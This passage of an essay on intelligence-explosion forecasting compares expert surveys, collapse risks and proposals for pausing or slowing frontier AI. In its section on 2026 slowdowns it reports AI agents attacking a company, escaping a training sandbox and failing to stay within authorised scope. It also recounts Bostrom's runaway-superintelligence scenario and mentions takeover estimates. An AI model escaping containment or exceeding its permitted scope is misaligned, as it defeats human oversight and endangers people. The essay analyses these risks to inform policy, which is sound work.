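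This agreement is weak evidence for a collapse because the scenarios hardly differ until about 2020. A model can match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about what ends it, just as early data cannot show where an S-curve will level off. Economists such as William Nordhaus also objected that the model underrated technology and prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Prices do little to reduce pollution that nobody has to pay for, so the objection is weaker against the version that collapses from pollution than against the standard run.

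Climate change is the main current example of such pollution. The Stern Review, which Bostrom cites, estimated that unchecked warming would reduce welfare as much as a permanent 5% to 20% fall in consumption per person. A loss of this size would be enormous, but it would not by itself return the world to poverty, because output per person rose by about 860% during the twentieth century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some researchers consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while others think the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored".

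The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies can collapse without running out of resources. In his account, societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure, but each addition eventually brings less benefit than the last, and a society that cannot cut back collapses. AI could postpone collapse by making administration cheaper, though a society that relied on AI for everything would have one more complicated system to maintain.

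### How likely forecasters think it is

Early estimates of the danger were high and hard to compare. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it at most a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century, though Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation rather than humanity. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he set no time limit and included futures in which people survive with their potential permanently ruined. He also warns that published estimates may be too high because people who think the danger is small seldom write books about it.

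The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, used stricter definitions. A catastrophe had to kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. These are their median estimates for the period up to 2100:

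| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Months of argument hardly brought the groups closer, but both evidently saw nuclear war mainly as a cause of collapse and AI as much more likely to cause extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' figures for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. The experts' ratios are roughly one in 15 and one in four. These ratios are approximate because the figures are medians, which do not combine exactly.

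The superforecasters' record on AI since then gives some reason to distrust their low figures. They expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. However, people can underestimate how fast AI will progress and still be right about its danger, and the Institute's follow-up found little connection between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

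A later survey asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. One would expect these figures to be higher than the tournament's, since the question included outcomes other than extinction and some versions set no deadline. The respondents' skill at building AI also doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting its effects.

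Specialists disagree even more about engineered diseases. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one study that calls the likelihood of extinction from such diseases "extremely low" and Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the next century. They also suggest that disasters may be more dangerous in combination. For example, a billion survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to control an epidemic.

### When the runaway is the collapse

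Bostrom's 2002 list of "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters, includes a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. If the machine had become superintelligent by improving itself, the intelligence explosion and the extinction would be a single event.

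Some disasters involving AI would be ordinary collapses that could prevent an intelligence explosion. Someone could use an AI that had stalled below human level to design a virus, or military AI could help a crisis escalate into nuclear war.

How forecasters count the overlapping case changes their figures considerably. Suppose someone divides the possible futures of this century as follows:

- A runaway that people survive: 20%
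- A runaway that kills everyone: 10%
- A collapse or extinction without a runaway: 10%
- None of these: 60%

With the same beliefs, the forecaster gives a 30% chance of a runaway and a 10% chance of collapse if the fatal runaway counts as a runaway, or a 20% chance of each if it counts as a collapse.

Two forecasters who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether new evidence makes collapse more likely, if only one of them counts fatal runaways as collapse. Suppose both put the chance of a runaway at 30%, and expect a third of runaways to be fatal and a seventh of other futures to end in collapse. If AI progress speeds up and they double the chance of a runaway to 60%, the chance of collapse without a runaway falls from 10% to about 6%, because fewer futures remain in which collapse could happen first. With fatal runaways included, the chance of collapse rises from 20% to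 about 26%.

The tournament's totals for extinction include extinction caused by AI. If the medians could simply be subtracted, removing AI would cut the experts' 6% roughly in half and the superforecasters' 1% by more than a third. The full total is the right figure for judging how likely people are to survive, but disasters caused by a runaway AI should be left out when estimating whether a disaster will stop AI from running away.

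## A deliberate halt or slowdown

People could also choose to prevent an intelligence explosion. Relinquishment means never building superhuman AI. A pause stops some or all development until a set date, or until developers meet a condition such as showing that their models are safe. A slowdown lets development continue but limits its speed. Relinquishment is the hardest to keep up because it has to last forever, whereas a slowdown might serve its purpose in a few years.

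Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, so a single mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He took hope from the example of biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. Broderick thought only political force could stop the Spike, but Vinge had argued in 1993 that even force would fail.

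### Vinge's argument against a ban

Vinge argued that progress would continue even if all the world's governments were in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings such a great advantage, "economic, military, even artistic". He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

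His conclusion follows only if many rivals can go ahead, a rival who breaks the ban gains a great deal, and the others are unlikely to notice in time. The number of rivals makes a large difference. If each has a 2% chance a year of successfully breaking the ban, it has an even chance of lasting about seven years with five rivals, but only about eight months with fifty.

The more a cheat stands to gain, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. Let *G* be what a cheat gains by succeeding, *L* what it loses if the others catch it in time, and *d* the chance that they do. A cheat comes out ahead on average if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*. If the gain is as large as the loss, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times as large, the chance has to be at least 90%.

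Fear could also reduce *G*, which Vinge seems to overlook. A government that expects a superhuman machine to escape its control gains little by building the first one. It may prefer that nobody builds one, in which case it mainly needs to know that its rivals are holding back too. But a government that believes it could control the machine would still be tempted to cheat, so a ban depends on agreement about the danger as well as inspections.

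Earlier attempts to limit technologies met these conditions to different degrees:

| Technology | Who could break the limit | Gain from doing so | Detection | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of industrial states | Large | Fairly easy, since making the fuel usually takes large plants | Nine nuclear states; in 1963 Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Biological weapons | Most states | Uncertain | Hard, since ordinary laboratories can do the work | The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly ran a vast programme |
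| Human cloning | Many laboratories | Small | Hard at first | No confirmed birth, although Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018 |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, with others months behind | Possibly enormous | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for ideas | Undecided |

Joy's example weakens his case for relinquishment, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it for years. The limits on human cloning have held, but hardly anyone would gain much by breaking them. Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for AI, because in both cases the potential gain is large and the equipment is hard to hide. But the leading nuclear powers kept their weapons, so it is a precedent for limiting AI rather than relinquishing it.

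In one respect, AI is easier to control than Vinge could have foreseen. The largest training runs use as much electricity as a town and need tens of thousands of advanced chips, nearly all of which are made by one company, TSMC. But many developers are close behind the leaders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates puts its own model about six months behind the best. So a ban would have to cover far more developers than the few now in front.

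Better software would make training runs easier to hide. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, because much of it depends on large experiments, but a limit on training alone would gradually become less effective. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Restricting research is harder than restricting training, because a researcher can develop a new idea without a large power supply.

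### The slowdowns of 2026

Several leading developers accepted delays in 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter about slowing down. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is less than a demand to begin one.

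In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says that this run restarted on 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

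Anthropic's slowdown was more deliberate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November as a follow-up to a September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, so the delay will set Anthropic's models back by less than six weeks.

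Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start. In October, Anthropic had also told investors that the delay was a risk, and it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. The October disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches admits, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up.

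These episodes are evidence that a leading company can sometimes wait despite competition. They hardly test Vinge's claim about prohibition, because each company chose its own terms and could resume when it liked. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which supports Vinge's reasoning.

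Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with an employee's access, could supply some of that knowledge. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with partial access can confirm that a company has stopped one training run but may miss another.

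### Limits by agreement and limits by law

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build it first and that the benefits would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause by one side, and asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

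His most original proposal is the speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, but it covers only models that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Suppose the first model in a runaway takes 60 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the last. Without a waiting period, ten or more generations take about four months in total. With a 14-day wait between generations, ten take about eight months, and with a wait of 60 to 90 days, they take between 22 and 31 months. A fixed wait also keeps the gap between generations from shrinking toward zero, as a minimum training time would. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the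 research while the new one waited. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, and, as Tech Trenches points out, the company decides what counts as safety.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

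OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. The proposal also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

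An agreement between companies also has an antitrust problem. NPR describes a lawsuit in which four customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal deal to slow AI development. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most computing power and money. A law could avoid the antitrust problem, and could spare smaller developers if its limits applied only to the most capable models.

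Political support for such a law was uncertain. President Trump dismissed fears of AI going rogue and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Nvidia also signed the accord, but in 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against putting kill switches in chips. Some plans for enforcing a halt would need such switches. Lotz writes that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

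Trump's remark about China is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. NPR reports that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither step limits what anyone may build.

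### What a few extra years are worth

Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, doubts that any of this would help much against an intelligence explosion. If AI sets off an explosion once it reaches some threshold of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith is a little more hopeful than Vinge, because he thinks people could slow AI progress if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could halt it.

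His arithmetic is right, but the value of two years depends on how people use them. Suppose an explosion is two years away and making it safe would take today's safety researchers six years. At the present pace they would finish a third of the work. Halving the pace of progress gives them four years, so they would finish two-thirds. If companies also move enough people to double the safety effort, the researchers finish with time to spare. But if safety research slows as much as everything else, perhaps because researchers need to study the newest models, the delay doesn't help.

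Smith also argues that people could not make an explosion safe, because AI would surpass alignment researchers as soon as the explosion began, and the superintelligence would then decide on its own alignment. This is a strong objection to postponing safety work until the explosion starts, but a less persuasive one to doing the work beforehand, unless the problems can only be found by studying superhuman systems.

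He also treats a slowdown as an even reduction in the pace of progress. But a waiting period between generations would slow progress mainly during the explosion, when generations would otherwise be shortest. In the example above, the 60-to-90-day rule stretches four months to about two years or more. People would have time to test each model before it built the next, although somebody would still need the authority to stop the process when a test went badly.

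### AI 2040

The most detailed scenario of a managed slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the decade to work on alignment.

In the plan described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Inspectors would probably check that data centres were running only existing models. After long negotiations, development resumes under joint rules. Research is made public so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough, and each side's newest computers are placed where the other can reach them. Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan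 not a forecast*, compares the result to nuclear deterrence, with each side able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapses.

The plan rejects a permanent pause (Plan S) because it would probably collapse within years or decades and would give covert projects more time to succeed. A ten-year delay also has a much clearer purpose than an indefinite one, but it would be too short if alignment took thirty years.

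Plan A prevents a runaway in AI research but allows something close to explosive economic growth. In its economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Even with the plan's limits on AI and robots, this would be far faster than any growth in history.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* treats a joint American and Chinese regulatory regime as essential to the plan. The plan's weakest assumption is that both governments will come to see superintelligence as a shared danger. One reader of the announcement doubts that politicians will think this way by 2028, as the scenario requires, and asks why a frightened American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that he now favours American regulation first, because slowing the United States would also slow China. It would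 slow China less if Chinese developers can make the same advances without learning from American models.

Verification has gaps that inspectors cannot easily close. The scenario considers a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail because it would need a great many chips. If someone found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, counting chips would not reveal the project. Even a missing shipment of chips could be either an accounting error or the start of a secret data centre, and a government that wanted the agreement to survive would have a reason to call it an error.

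## How the scenarios are judged and what probabilities they get

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so its plan has to be achievable but, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to be likely. People who call one future plausible and another implausible usually rely on one or more of seven criteria, each of which shows less than they often think.

### What each criterion can establish

A stated mechanism, such as Good's loop or the soot behind a nuclear famine, shows how a future could come about and what would prevent it, but not that it is likely. A claim without a mechanism is hard to check. For example, Broderick suggested that something structural might hold minds at the human level, but unless we know what it is, we can't tell whether it applies to machines.

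Past trends are a good guide to next year but rarely help predict when a trend will break, as von Foerster's doomsday formula showed. Physical limits rule out some futures, such as 2% growth for 10,000 years, but they seldom help predict the next decade.

Stability matters only for futures that have to last, such as permanent relinquishment. An intelligence explosion doesn't need to be stable, since a few years could be enough for it to happen.

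Each additional step a scenario requires lowers its probability. Early signs let people test a forecast while they can still act on it, but only if rival forecasts would lead them to expect different signs. Rapid AI progress in 2026, for example, fits both an intelligence explosion and slow change.

A forecasting method's track record is evidence about the forecaster rather than the scenario. This evidence is often the hardest to gather, because most of these scenarios have never happened, and someone who accurately predicts next year's AI test scores may still be wrong about 2100.

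| Future | Mechanism | Past trends | Physical limits | Stability | Steps | Early signs | Record of such forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI; estimates of returns fall on both sides of the threshold | AI progress fast, perhaps faster since late 2025 | Allow a long run but no infinity | Not needed | Several at once: automation, high returns, enough compute | Doubling times keep shrinking | Early dates failed; later ones are still open |
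| Stall | Money, chips or data run short, or methods stop improving | Common for single methods, not yet for AI as a whole | Require one eventually | Weak; one new method can end it | One shortage can start it; every alternative must fail for it to last | Flat scores on tests with room left | Poor for a stall at 2025 levels |
| Slow change | People and organisations adapt slowly | Fits electricity | No conflict | Decades | Few | AI use rises but growth does not | Good for past technologies, untested for AI that can do nearly all work |
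| Steady growth | Weak once AI replaces human researchers | Fits rich countries since the late nineteenth century, not the last 10,000 years | Energy becomes a problem within centuries | Weak | Few now, many over centuries | Growth stays near its present rate | Good over a decade or two |
| Collapse | War, disease, hunger or scarcity | Local cases only | No conflict | Survivors would probably rebuild | Any one of several disasters | Some, but a war can start within hours | Many dated warnings failed; rare disasters leave little to score |
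| Deliberate halt | Law, agreement or force | Partial limits on nuclear weapons and cloning | No conflict | Weak; it has to hold every year | Every capable developer must comply | Inspections and binding limits | Too few forecasts to judge |

The table doesn't rank the scenarios, because the weight of each column, and so the plausibility of each scenario, depends on the period considered. Steady growth is a reasonable forecast for ten years but among the worst for a thousand. Collapse is unlikely in any given year but much harder to rule out over many centuries.

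### The trap of detailed stories

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

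A future that requires several likely steps can be less probable than one that any of several unlikely routes could bring about. If a future requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or 33%. If another future can be reached by any of three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%.

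People who use the first calculation against a scenario often forget that steps can share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and each step has a 98% chance if it is easy and a 62% chance if it is hard. Each step still has an average chance of 80%, but the chance that all five happen is now 50%. With alternative routes, a shared cause lowers the chance that at least one works. Suppose all three routes depend on cheap computing power, and each has a 40% chance with it and none without it. If there is a 50% chance of getting that computing power, the chance that at least one route works falls from 49% to 39%.

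Broderick's list of routes to a Spike is weaker evidence that one will happen than its length suggests, because uploading and nanotechnology may both need advanced AI first. Sceptics underestimate the probability of an intelligence explosion when they multiply the probabilities of the steps in one route and ignore the other routes.

### Dates that have come and gone

Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In his essay from that year, Broderick collected newer predictions of when human-level machines or the Spike would arrive. Peter Cochrane, a technologist at British Telecom, gave 2016, Yudkowsky 2005 to 2020, and Kurzweil 2029. Vinge had written in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

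Good's and Cochrane's dates and Yudkowsky's range have all passed without such a machine. Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates are still open, and they look far less eccentric than they did in 2000. The earlier failures are weak evidence against these later dates, because the earliest dates in any list are tested first.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third of the forecasters in a larger collection of AI predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whenever they made it. A prediction at that range can excite people with little risk of embarrassing the forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this finding comes from a limited dataset. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but they later agreed with AI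 Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, that a spreadsheet error had produced this result.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports how forecasts changed in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 one, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If respondents had always expected AI in 20 years, the date would have become a year later every year. They evidently changed their minds in response to events, though an 18-year wait also falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range.

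Forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and it scored 50.3%. They overestimated progress in classifying images that had been deliberately altered to fool the model, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

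In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems in 2026. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These two records can both be accurate, because a benchmark is much narrower than general intelligence. An expert might underestimate every test score and still be right that systems that pass the tests have a long way to go. Past underestimates are a reason to forecast the next benchmark result earlier, but a weaker reason to forecast superintelligence earlier by the same number of years.

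Detailed models can also be badly wrong because of one input. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast gave an even chance of transformative AI by around 2050, based on how much computing power training might need. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she and Davidson had assumed. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at the observed rate.

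### What surveys and forecasting platforms expect

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% thought this at least as likely as not. Some of them may have meant slightly less than an even chance, because the middle answer covered 41% to 60%. The question didn't specify when AI would take over research.

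In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up about tenfold within two years of machines being able to outdo people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. The 20% corresponds to a sudden explosion, while the 80% also includes slower accelerations.

Small changes in a survey question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which presents the 2023 survey results, reports an even chance that unaided machines will be able to outperform people in every possible task by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. The date is 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so its automation logically should not come later. The gap between the two dates narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56 in the December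 2024 survey, and nobody has fully explained why the gap exists.

For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. About one in ten replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. The sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

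In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its expert panel about general AI, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combined, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

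In July 2026, two prominent questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had much earlier median dates. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The median for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. This system must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. Forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will run such tests.

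| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than strong professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
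| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes four tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |

Researchers disagree about whether AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers in which 26% said it did, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. The sample is small, but the spread of answers suggests that respondents had quite different systems in mind.

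### The paper by 22 researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, defines an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

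Their main claim is that an explosion is possible. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for one but are probably approaching it, and cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. They examine four frictions: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard tasks indirect, and say direct evidence on slow processes is lacking. If each friction independently had a 20% chance of blocking the explosion, there would be a 41% chance that none of them did.

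For diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back.

In the standard growth equation, a tenfold acceleration requires software to become about 130 times as efficient at the top of that range (*r* = 1.9) and a million times as efficient at the bottom (*r* = 1.2). Eth and Davidson's rough figure for the human brain suggests that training could become about a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning. By that measure, the software would have to be only slightly better than the brain at *r* = 1.9, but about 10,000 times better at *r* = 1.2.

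Agreement among 22 prominent people is some evidence, especially since some of them run AI research. But Davidson and Eth are among the authors, and the estimates of *r* come from existing work, so the paper is better evidence of how seriously leading researchers take the possibility than of how likely it is.

### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project publishes unusually explicit forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest method in the update extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up in August 2026 at 2 times, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought a speed-up of 20 times would be enough for an Automated Coder.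 The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is about four and a quarter doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months gives November 2027, and eight months gives June 2029.

All three used the same model but chose their own inputs and adjusted the results by judgement. Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible:

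| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on how soon it could happen, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart. Lifland allowed more for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier model, preferring 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

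In the same update, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, the 16 months since publication had brought 12 months of the story's progress. The grade depends on which measures are counted and how they are combined. The group acknowledged clear misses: China had apparently not merged its AI projects, AI companies were less secure than in the story, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. *AI 2027* had also been a fast scenario from the start. *Introducing AI 2027* compared it to an 80th-percentile case and said that Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028.

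On 10 November the group moved its forecast for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to thezvi, Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

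METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They therefore kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, and these gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

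How much to change a forecast after such a surprise depends on how much one trusts the measurement. Suppose the model's 4% was reasonable, and METR's method would detect a real speed-up of this size 80% of the time. If the method would also report such a speed-up 20% of the time when there was none, the probability that the speed-up is real rises only to 14%. If that false-positive rate were 2%, the probability would rise to 63%. At the low end of METR's own range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

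The agreement between the methods is also weaker than it looks, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic, either directly or through METR. The model may have been wrong in August, as its authors now think, in which case its 4% is not very informative. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

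### Why informed people differ by decades

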